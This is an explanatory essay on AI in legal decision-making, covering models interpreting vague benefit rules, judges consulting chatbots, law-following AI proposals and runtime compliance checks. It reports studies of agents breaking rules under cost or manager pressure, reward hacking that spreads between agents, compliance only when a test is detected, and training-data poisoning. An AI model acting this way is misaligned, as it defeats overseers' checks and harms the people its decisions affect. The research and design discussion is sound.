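Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) reproduces an abstract that divides the cases rules cannot settle into three kinds. Some are new, some involve known facts that may or may not meet a standard, and some require weighing things that have no common scale. "Good reason" mostly produces cases where the facts are known but it is unclear whether they qualify. The hardship waiver mostly requires the agency to weigh one family's need against fairness to everyone who was refused.

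### Three ways to decide "good reason"

Grace earns 1,400 a month from part-time work. She left a full-time warehouse job when her father had a stroke. Her brother lives nearby, and she did not ask her employer for leave.

The agency could send the question to an official, who would read Grace's letter, the medical evidence and earlier decisions, then return a finding with reasons for the program to use. This is slow, and officials differ in their findings. It also works only if the claim is identified as needing a person, so Fuller's cases may never reach an official. A language model can still help with the reading. *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023) describes giving GPT-4 passages from court cases so that it can explain how courts have applied a vague term, while the reader decides whether the term fits.

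Alternatively, a language model could decide, using the text of the scheme, Grace's letter and the agency's instructions, and return "yes" or "no" with a paragraph of reasons. It can respond to details nobody planned for, such as the brother. But the answer may depend on how the agency phrased the question or which model it bought, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

In a hybrid design like Jersey's "AI sandwich", the model finds the facts and a logic program applies the rule:

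```
Model, from Grace's letter:   income = 1,400
                              gave up income = yes
                              explanation = father's stroke
Still needed:                 good reason = ?
Logic program:                grant if income is under 2,000
                              and the tenant is not disqualified
```

If the model decides whether there was "good reason", the agency is still leaving the decision to the model, and the program's list of rules makes the result look more certain than it is. If an official decides, the agency saves time only on the rest of the claim.

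The agency could also break "good reason" into smaller facts, such as whether the relative needed daily care and whether anyone else could provide it. The model can look for those facts more reliably. But it may then reject Grace's claim automatically because she has a brother, even if he works nights or has not spoken to their father in years.

Soni and Kennedy mention a team at Stony Brook University that reported 100% accuracy with a system in which a model extracts knowledge and Prolog reasons from it. A perfect score requires questions with agreed answers, so this result is weak evidence of how the system would handle cases in the penumbra. Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications*, instead use a model after the reasoning is done, to explain a Prolog system's conclusions to people without legal training. They had experts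 assess the explanations but did not calculate an error rate, so it is unknown how often such a system would invent law, as the models in Jersey's trial did.

### Judges who consulted a chatbot

Some judges have asked AI models what words mean. In *Snell* (2024), a US federal appeals court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom disclosed in a separate opinion that he had consulted ChatGPT, although the landscaping question did not determine the outcome. In a later case, *Deleon*, he asked about "physically restrained" because the issue was whether threatening someone with a gun counts. Newsom argued that because models learn from everything from novels to gossip, they can predict how ordinary people use words. By *Deleon*, he was describing models as an aid alongside dictionaries.

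Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals tested what counts as common knowledge by asking a model whether a dog would come to harm if its owner left it in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes these cases and the supporters' argument that models could be more accurate than a judge's intuition and could stop judges from choosing whichever dictionary suits them.

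John Howard, of the same court as Deahl, has since co-written a paper on which tasks a court could use a model for without violating due process, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026).

Even a perfect survey of how people use the word "vehicle" would not solve Fuller's problem. Nearly everyone would agree that an ambulance is a vehicle, but few would conclude that a rule against vehicles in the park requires it to stay out while someone there is having a heart attack.

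Critics also doubt that models measure usage at all. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) think a model probably draws more on what people have written about words, in dictionaries and forums, than on how people use them. Someone could also tamper with a model's training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports a speaker's warning, based on research at Google, that spending $60 on expired web domains could be enough to plant a false fact there.

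Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They also argue that no experiment can prove a model's interpretation correct, because there is no set of correct legal interpretations to check it against. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tried to create one by removing a negotiated term from real contracts and asking people and language models to predict it from the rest. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Where the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models' score fell to about 60%, still higher than that of any human group.

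This is good evidence that models can fill gaps in commercial contracts, but it does not apply well to "good reason". The grant's drafters left that question to whoever decides the claim, rather than writing a precise answer that somebody then deleted.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, argues that even if a model reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly, people could still ask whether its output deserves the authority of law, a question that test scores cannot answer. This objection is strongest for courts, whose rulings bind others, and weaker for an initial grant decision that a person can replace.

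### The same question in different words

Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways. One version swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same verdict for all 138 disputes when asked the plainest question. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of more than 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes.

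The figure of nine makes the models look worse than they were. One wording asked whether the model *disagreed* that someone was *not* covered, which confuses people too, and a single inconsistent answer rules out a perfect score. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. They were suitable for testing Newsom's argument about training data, but they are a poor guide to the agents now on sale.

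The scoring method may also exaggerate models' sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of the apparent sensitivity on general benchmarks disappeared when another model graded the answers. But *FramingQA* (2026) gives examples of models plainly contradicting themselves. In one, a model was told that a user was starting a small-claims action, and it agreed both that this was a question about courts and that it was not.

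The choice of model can affect the result more than the choice of words. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better deal was available and compensation would fully cover the other side's loss. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers also disagree on this question, but a client can ask for a lawyer's view before hiring them.

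### Models and judges on the same case

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the appeal, a general convicted of aiding war crimes argued that he had not specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The experimenters varied whether the general seemed remorseful or contemptuous, which was meant to be legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier ruling, which was relevant but not binding, supported or undermined the conviction.

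GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the general was sympathetic and the earlier ruling supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Law students in a follow-up study behaved more like the model. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it follows legal rules and ignores other considerations. They say that checks with many other models largely confirmed the result.

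Calling GPT-4o "formalist" slightly overstates how closely it followed precedent. When the earlier ruling favored reversing the conviction, the model still upheld it about three-quarters of the time, so it may have been inclined to agree with the lower court. The comparison with the judges was also uneven, because the model read summaries of the longest documents and the judges had only an hour. With 31 judges spread over four versions, a few votes change the percentages a lot.

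In a further test, which is more relevant to the housing grant, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The general's attitude still made no significant difference, but the earlier ruling no longer affected its decisions. An agency that adds "consider hardship" to its instructions may likewise cause a change it didn't intend.

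In an April 2026 lecture, Posner reported a second comparison of judges and AI models, this time on deciding which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models made none. Here "mistake" means a departure from the law. But according to a passage from the study quoted on Hacker News, where the law sets a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the standard allows.

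In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared about 50,000 decisions by people and three models from 2024 and 2025, and found a similar rigidity in the models. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. In related experiments on contracts, described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes shared a loss with someone in real hardship, but GPT-4o almost never did. This suggests that such a model might apply the hardship waiver poorly, though newer models may behave differently.

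When a rule is clear, it is useful for a model to resist irrelevant emotion. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories barely changed models' decisions under clear rules, but notes that this may not hold in ambiguous cases. An agency would most want help with those ambiguous cases.

### One reading of "good reason" for every tenant

Supporters of automation often count consistency as a gain, and it could be one for Grace, since with human officials her grant may depend on who handles her letter. But if a single model misreads a rule, it applies that misreading just as consistently.

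Suppose 1,000 tenants a year leave work to care for a parent, and a court would accept the reason in every case. Ten officials handle 100 claims each, and each has a one-in-five chance of reading "good reason" too narrowly, perhaps by requiring that no other relative could have helped. On average, the agency wrongly refuses 200 tenants. If a single model handles all the claims with the same one-in-five chance of misreading the phrase, the average is still 200, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. If the officials interpret the phrase independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about one in ten million. Real officials share training and guidance, so the chance is higher, though still far below one in five.

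Disagreement between officials also helps to expose mistakes. An adviser who sees one carer get the grant and another be refused it has grounds to complain. If the model wrongly refuses every carer, the refusals look like correct applications of the law.

The case for the model is stronger if it is more accurate. With a one-in-fifty chance of misreading, the average falls to 20 wrongful refusals. The agency can also correct the model's instructions once and decide the whole year's claims again, which is easier than retraining ten people. This only helps if somebody looks for the mistake, for instance by having officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's answer.

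Using one model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Grace might write that she "had to leave when Dad had his stroke", while another tenant in the same position writes that she "resigned voluntarily to help at home". If the model responds to the wording, decisions will vary with how the letter is written instead of which official reads it, and tenants whose own agents know which phrases work will do best. The agency could ask the model each question in several forms, including a negative one, and send the claim to an official whenever the answers conflict. Posner would still have a person decide close calls, "so we can argue about it".

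### Who has the last word

The legislature can settle the question by amending the scheme, for example to say that caring for a parent is always a good reason. Until it does, the agency applies its own interpretation, which a court can overrule. American courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), so those courts now decide the meaning themselves.

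A model's developer has no legal authority to decide what "good reason" means, but its training choices determine how the model interprets whatever the agency's instructions leave open. An update could change the answer for every carer without anyone at the agency deciding to change it. Balkinization's *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024) argues that AI never removes value judgements from legal interpretation and only moves them to other stages. In the housing agency, some would move to the official who chooses the model and writes its instructions.

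Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties to a contract could agree in advance which model will help resolve their disputes, but a tenant cannot negotiate such a clause with a benefits agency. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes that the judiciary run its own secure environment for testing advanced models, which would at least let judges see how a model behaves before relying on it.

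The agency can keep control of what "good reason" means by writing its interpretation into the model's instructions and publishing it. A court could then approve or reject that interpretation, but only once a refused tenant had brought a case. The agency should also stay on one version of the model, and rerun a set of already decided claims on any update before accepting it.

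## Designing agents that obey the law

Suppose the tenant has a weekend job that raises their income from 1,900 to 2,300, and tells their AI agent to leave the job off the grant claim. Or a manager at the housing agency tells the agency's AI agent to find no hardship in any claim until the new budget arrives. Both orders are unlawful. A human assistant or a housing officer might refuse, partly from conscience and partly because they could lose their job or be prosecuted for obeying. An AI agent has no job or liberty to lose, so whether it refuses depends on how its developer built it.

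### The argument for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves and require people to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. These "law-following AIs" are loyal to their principals, but only within the law.

Under agency law, a human agent has to obey only lawful instructions, and one who commits fraud on a principal's orders is personally liable. Agency law developed on the assumption that every agent has this separate obligation to the law, but an AI agent does not. If its developer trains it only to be loyal, it may become what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever the expected gain to its principal outweighs the trouble a breach could cause. It would be more useful to a lawbreaker than a human accomplice, who might refuse or lose their nerve.

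Fines and lawsuits against the principal would discourage some lawbreaking by AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues think they are too weak alone, because breaches can be hard to detect and governments are often immune from suit. They imagine an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the statute allows suits only against a "person" and the state may be immune.

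O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue most strongly for applying their proposal to government, where an agent would have to pass a test of lawfulness before deployment. They are unsure how far to extend it to private users. They also point out that the law already places similar requirements on companies, which are artificial actors too. People can form a company only for lawful purposes, a director who deliberately makes it break the law breaches a duty, and a court can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

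A developer could instead train agents to follow ethical values, but then people will ask whose values they are. In early 2024 Google's image generator, tuned to show a range of people, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Many critics concluded that such products reflected the politics of the companies' employees. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law a more legitimate target, because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. This argument is persuasive for a democracy with independent courts but much less so under an unelected government, and companies may sell the same agent in both places.

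O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent could have legal duties without having rights, since the law already separates the two by giving young children rights but few duties. For offences that require intent, they suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the agent's information would have expected the harm. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds working precedents in Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts. These are not legal persons, but each has its own tax identity and assets, and people can bring claims against it. An AI agent set up in this way could hold money to compensate its victims. Without such a fund, a duty on the agent would achieve little, and most of the pressure to obey the law would have to come from duties on people, such as a rule that makes whoever deploys an AI henchman strictly liable.

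### Law as a guide to what people want

Developers could also build agents that obey the law without waiting for new legal duties. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose holding an agent to the rules that would bind a human doing the same work, whether or not those rules apply to software. They would also borrow the law's methods, for instance by using courts' techniques of interpretation to clarify the written principles on which developers train their models. They treat the law as a minimum. An agent that flatters its user into a poor decision may break no law, so developers would still need other safeguards.

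In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay treats law more as something agents can learn from than as a limit on them. Instructions to agents are incomplete in the same way as contracts and statutes, whose gaps courts have filled case by case for centuries, in decisions that record what people expect of each other. On this view, contract law can help a tenant's agent work out what a vague instruction probably means, and the agent can learn from public law what to avoid. It can learn from a rule even if nobody could enforce that rule against it. Nay would have only humans make law, so that it continues to reflect human views.

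But the law is an incomplete record of what people want. Nay concedes that it reflects the history of political power. It also barely covers much of what matters to a tenant, such as a quiet street.

### Which laws, and how sure the agent must be

Developers cannot yet build the instruction "obey the law" into an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, rather than wanting agents to follow every law perfectly. Leaving a weekend job off a benefit claim would fall under these priority laws almost anywhere, but a minor breach of a website's terms of service probably would not.

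Someone must also decide whose law applies. The tenant, the developer and the servers may be in three different countries, and the agent's acts may affect people in a fourth. Kolt and colleagues suggest starting with the rules courts already use for cross-border disputes. The housing grant is an easy case because the scheme belongs to one state. The question is harder when an agent sends the tenant's payslips to a foreign landlord, since one country may require a disclosure that another forbids.

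Even within one country, the agent may not know whether an act is illegal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might then act on very unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. That doesn't work for the many rules on government that never come before a court. The agent would also have to leave some facts out of its prediction, such as that a judge takes bribes or that the agent could hide the evidence.

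The agent then needs a threshold for refusing. Suppose tenants send an agent 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unlawful, and the agent refuses 95% of the unlawful requests and 5% of the lawful ones. It stops 19 unlawful requests but also turns away 49 lawful ones, so most of the requests it refuses are lawful. A lower threshold, which makes the agent refuse more often, makes sense when the harm would be serious and permanent. For smaller risks, the agent could instead warn the tenant or suggest a lawyer.

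Refusing to act can also be risky. If tenants must report a pay rise within a month, an agent that stops work because it is unsure of the rule may make the tenant miss the deadline.

Some laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues state that a well-aligned system must not carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about cases such as a lawful tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. If an agent chose which laws to obey, the problem of whose values it follows would return, and its choices could affect far more people than those of one official acting on conscience. They mention international human rights law as a possible outside standard. Strict obedience can also do harm, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency, and some civil disobedience has improved the law.

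If agents follow court rulings closely, a single judge's mistake could change the conduct of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that applies to these agents to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

An agent could also be required to report the unlawful orders it refuses. Refusal alone may achieve little, because the tenant can try another company's agent. Directors of American companies already have to monitor for violations by others in the company, which is some precedent for a duty to report. However, if the agent in the invented example reported every request it refused, it would report 49 lawful requests and 19 unlawful ones. Tenants would also learn to withhold information from their agents, including facts that would help their claims.

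The best rule probably depends on whom the agent serves. A tenant's agent could refuse and explain why. An agency's agent works for the public, so it should also record the manager's order where an auditor will see it.

### Compliance only under observation

Hernandez Delgado accepts the legal side of the proposal but doubts that anyone can build such an agent. An agent might learn to obey the law only when it detects a test, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The concern draws on experiments from 2024 in which capable models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation, and on later experiments in which agents ignored explicit prohibitions.

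O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this in advance, acknowledging that current training methods cannot guarantee that an agent will follow even its own principal's wishes. The objection therefore applies equally to training agents to follow ethical values, and gives no reason to prefer those to law. It is a stronger objection to the plan for testing agents before deployment, since a good result is weak evidence if the agent can tell a test from real work. Hernandez Delgado would add tests that look for changes in behaviour between settings, training that makes lawfulness part of a model's self-concept, and monitoring after release. Kolt and colleagues recommend deliberate attempts to provoke violations that standard tests miss. Checks outside the model, which do not depend on its dispositions, are another safeguard.

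Hernandez Delgado also argues that the choice between law and values is partly an illusion, because an agent that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes, and one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which requires values. This is largely right, as Fuller's example of the sleeper in the railway station suggests. But the values involved are narrower than a developer's whole ethical outlook, and people can argue about them using public material such as the statute's text and earlier cases. Kolt and colleagues add that developers could adapt for agents the legal profession's rules against abusing the letter of the law, such as the ban on frivolous claims.

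### How agents behave when breaking a rule would help

Agents can break the law without anyone ordering them to. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a start-up whose founder asks agents for market research, a prototype and a pitch to investors. All three tasks are lawful, but the agents might breach websites' terms, infringe a patent or mislead investors while doing them.

Several benchmarks now test for this kind of failure. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests in 600 categories across six areas of EU law and checks whether their actions are legal. Giving the agents the text of the regulation helped but did not ensure compliance. The benchmark does not cover tasks with several steps, a serious limit because an agent can reach a lawful result by an unlawful route. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) therefore presents a test that follows the whole process. *Agentic Evaluation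 of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of complying with US copyright law.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, examined what makes agents give way. They set up twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat and asked for toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. The researchers then varied the wording of the rule and the fine for breaking it. These are the percentages of runs in which six of the models chose a certified vendor:

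| Model | Rule "requires" certified vendors | Same rule, with a small fine and unlikely audit | Prompt only mentions that a regulation exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

In the second column of results, the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule, and an audit was unlikely. On cost alone, the company should break the rule. Gemini 3 Flash usually recommended doing so, although it had always complied when the prompt mentioned no fine. This is how O'Keefe and colleagues expect a henchman to behave, but five of the twelve models still complied every time.

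The third column is weaker evidence of lawbreaking, because the prompt did not spell out what the regulation required. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the twelve models. These figures may make the agents look less compliant than they were, since one version of the prompt told them the rule was not mandatory.

Pressure from managers and employees also caused many violations, and company instructions to comply reduced these violations but did not eliminate them. Neither standard benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. An agency would therefore have to test the model it planned to buy under the pressures it expected the model to face.

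The agents mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so a supervisor who read that reasoning could have caught most of them. Open rationalisation seems more common than secret defection, at least in these models. Stronger models are now available and may behave differently.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that obeys a rule when it works alone may break it in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

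Of the agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The cheating rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work, and 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The agents seem to have taken acceptance partly as permission. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and had not read that statement.

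Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They may have copied the method because a rejected cheat still shows working code that passes the test.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

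Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut the number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A model can therefore resist the effect, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The agents that cheated broke a task instruction, not a law, and honest work could never pass the test. Real legal tasks usually offer some lawful way to succeed, so agents could cheat much less often on them.

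A shortcut could still spread among the housing agency's agents if they share a file of completed claims. One agent might close a difficult claim by entering "no hardship" without reading the tenant's letter. If the system marks the claim as complete, other agents may do the same. The agency should therefore test its agents together, with access to each other's work. When it finds a shortcut, it should remove the example from the shared file, since marking it as rejected would leave the method there for others to copy.

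## Checking an agent's acts against rules before they take effect

Even an agent trained to obey the law may break a rule under pressure or copy another agent's shortcut. An agency can guard against this with a runtime check, separate software that tests each proposed act before it takes effect. The check works however the agent was trained, as long as every act must go through it.

### Preventing breaches or punishing them

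Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. In research on multi-agent systems, where many programs interact, they distinguish between regimentation, which makes breaking a norm impossible, and enforcement, which leaves agents free to break it but punishes them if they do. A station barrier that opens only for a valid ticket is an example of regimentation, and an inspector who fines passengers travelling without one is an example of enforcement. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) notes that regimentation may limit agents' autonomy, while sanctions aim to encourage them to comply in future.

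The historical model for runtime checks is the electronic institution, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. In an electronic auction, for example, the software might accept bids only from registered buyers and only while bidding is open, so a late bid would have no effect. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues criticised existing systems for relying mostly on behavioural constraints, which severely limited agents' autonomy.

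Punishment leaves agents freer than checking their acts in advance, but it works only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. In the toner experiment, buying from the uncertified vendor saved $2,400. If inspectors caught one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed $24,000 to make compliance cheaper.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proves a further limit. Perfect enforcement is never stable in a system that rewards monitors only when they find a post that breaks the rules. If the monitors caught every such post, nobody would break the rules. The monitors would then get no reward and stop looking, and people would have reason to break the rules again. The designer can still make violations as rare as they like. Software that automatically checks every act avoids this problem because it needs no reward, but the people who review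 its alarms may still lose interest if they rarely find a real violation.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* points out that blocking a command does not guarantee a physical result. Software can stop a building's agent from turning off the heating, but the flats will still get cold if the boiler fails. Checking proposed acts also can't detect a failure to act. If the housing agency must decide every claim within 30 days, the check will miss any claim for which the agent proposes no decision, so the agency needs a separate timer.

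### The steps of a runtime check

Suppose the agency's agent wants to refuse a tenant who earns 2,100 and whose letter mentions a disabled child. A runtime check could work like this:

1. Proposed act. The agent submits "refuse this claim, income too high" in a fixed format. It cannot send the refusal letter itself.
2. Facts. The check looks up the tenant's income and reads the claim. It should use the agency's records instead of the agent's summary, because an agent that misread a payslip would pass on the same wrong figure.
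3. Applicable rules. The check finds the version of the scheme in force on the relevant date, along with the limits on the agent's own authority. One limit might be that the agent cannot refuse a claim that mentions possible hardship.
4. Verdict. The check allows the act, blocks it or sends it to a person. Here it sends the claim to an official who has the power to waive the threshold.
5. Record. The system stores the proposal, the facts, the version of each rule, the verdict and the official's decision.
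6. Withdrawal of authority. If officials keep overturning the agent's proposed refusals, the agency suspends its power to make them, and those claims go straight to staff.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published by Natasha Blycha and colleagues in November 2026, sets out one of the most detailed designs for such a check, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A component called the legal interlock runs alongside the agent and tests each act that has legal consequences against "smart legal instruments", which are signed contracts or policies that combine ordinary legal text with clauses that software can evaluate. Every agent acts for an identified person or organisation and is bound to these instruments. The main one is a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, when it must ask a person and how to shut it down. A separate contract governs how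 two organisations' agents may deal with each other.

Some clauses, such as a payment ceiling, are deterministic, meaning they always give the same result for the same input. Others, such as a rule against misleading customers, depend on the meaning of words. These go to an evaluator that the parties choose in advance. The evaluator can be a person, a particular AI model or a combination.

A drafter can also attach a deterministic clause to a vague one without defining the vague one. In one example, an agent that buys cinema tickets must act "as a good agent". The attached code only requires it to call home five times a day for instructions, and to buy nothing if nobody answers. Blycha and colleagues argue that their design escapes the usual objection that nobody can write "reasonable" as code. It does, but only because the code does not test for reasonableness. An agent that calls home on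 time may still fail to act as a good agent, and unless the parties have also appointed an evaluator, a person or a court has to decide afterwards whether it did.

The interlock can allow an act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to a server that holds current information about the agent's authority. It denies anything that the contract between the two organisations does not permit. If the contract permits an act but the agent's mandate does not clearly cover it, the interlock escalates the act. A machine-learning component may make the check stricter by learning from the responsible person's past decisions, but it can never turn a denial into an approval. The parties limit how strict the check can become, since wrongly blocking a payment could put the principal in breach of contract.

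When one bank pays another, the paying bank's interlock checks the amount against its agent's limit, the client's instruction and the contract between the banks. If the amount is over the limit, the interlock must consult the server before releasing the money. The receiving bank's agent has its own interlock, which applies the same shared clauses. Each interlock records the version of the clauses, the verdict, the time and a digital fingerprint of the payment details. The details stay with the banks unless one of the legal instruments requires otherwise.

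If the client withdraws the instruction, the server notifies the interlock, which refuses any further payment. Withdrawing an agent's authority also cancels the authority of any agents it has created. Under ordinary agency law, a principal can remain bound to an outsider who has not heard that the agent's authority has ended. AULA shortens the time this can last by automatically notifying the other side's interlock. A bank that misses the notice can rely on the agent's credential only until it expires, so an early expiry date reduces the risk.

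Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Badly drafted instruments can do more harm than they prevent. The system can record that a named person approved an act but cannot make that person think about it. It can refuse to deal with unregistered agents but has no control over them. A contract between two companies also does not settle what they owe an outsider they harm.

AULA's biggest limit is that nobody has yet shown it reduces harm. Simulations comparing agents with and without it were still running on a supercomputer when the paper appeared. The claim that it makes certain failures impossible still needs a formal specification, and there are no figures yet for how much the checks slow an agent down.

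Simpler checks have better evidence behind them. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports a study in which Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed rules around four leading language models used for public-sector advice. The layer controlled which sources the models could use, required citations, and declined high-risk questions or sent them to a person. Every model did better with the layer, across about 12,600 scored answers. In an earlier study of ten models, a similar layer cut the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered much less. But these systems only answered single questions, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino do not recommend their design for agents that act.

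### A version built on a blockchain

*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording agents' acts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and is very hard to alter. Each agent is active, under warning or suspended, and a violation by an active agent puts it under warning. Software compares the agent's decision with machine-readable rules. If it finds a violation, it identifies the fact that caused it and the smallest change that would make the act lawful. In one example, an agent has hired a 16-year-old full-time, and the software explains that part-time work would be legal. This is more useful than a bare refusal because the agent learns how to finish the task lawfully.

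The design measures compliance by how far the agent's decision overlaps with what the rules permit, and the operator chooses how much overlap is enough. Chaffer and colleagues would normally require a complete match but would accept less where some non-compliance is tolerable. Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues write in *Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems* that compliance managers may take a more flexible approach to voluntary technical standards. Accepting a partial match could therefore suit those standards, but it does not suit binding law. A decision that breaks one binding rule is unlawful even if it follows all the others, and the broken rule may be one that protects a person affected by the decision, such as a tenant.

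A ledger that is hard to alter is also hard to correct or erase, which is a problem for benefit claims that describe illnesses and family troubles. AULA's digital fingerprints would expose less of this personal information.

Chaffer and colleagues take inspiration for settling disputes from Kleros, an online arbitration service in which jurors decide cases. In an early test, people could win a reward for getting a picture that "clearly" showed a cat onto a list of dogs. Someone submitted a white cat in the snow, and the jurors decided that the cat was not clear enough. The blockchain could hold the money and carry out the ruling, but people still had to interpret "clearly". For disputes involving AI agents, Chaffer and colleagues suggest that a rotating committee of agents with good compliance records could act as judges. They also draw on a Google DeepMind proposal to leave novel or high-stakes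 cases to human experts. The paper reports no experiments with the design and deliberately leaves open who would govern the system.

### Turning policy documents into tests

Someone also has to write the rules that a check applies. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that extracts them from policy documents. The system divides a document into paragraphs and picks out passages that probably contain a duty or a ban. A language model then records each rule in a fixed format that covers who must comply, what the rule requires, its conditions and exceptions, and what evidence would show compliance. Further steps repair incomplete rules, merge duplicates and mark which rules are testable.

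The system produced 427 distinct rules, 385 of them from four named documents: part of the EU's AI Act, a US risk-management framework, the US health-privacy rule known as HIPAA, and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. It marked 58.8% of the rules as testable, and the share ranged from a third for the AI Act to 86% for HIPAA. But only 50 rules could be tested from an AI system's inputs and outputs, and none of those came from the AI Act. The other testable rules need evidence such as logs or settings. They may help an auditor, but they are less useful for checking a single proposed act.

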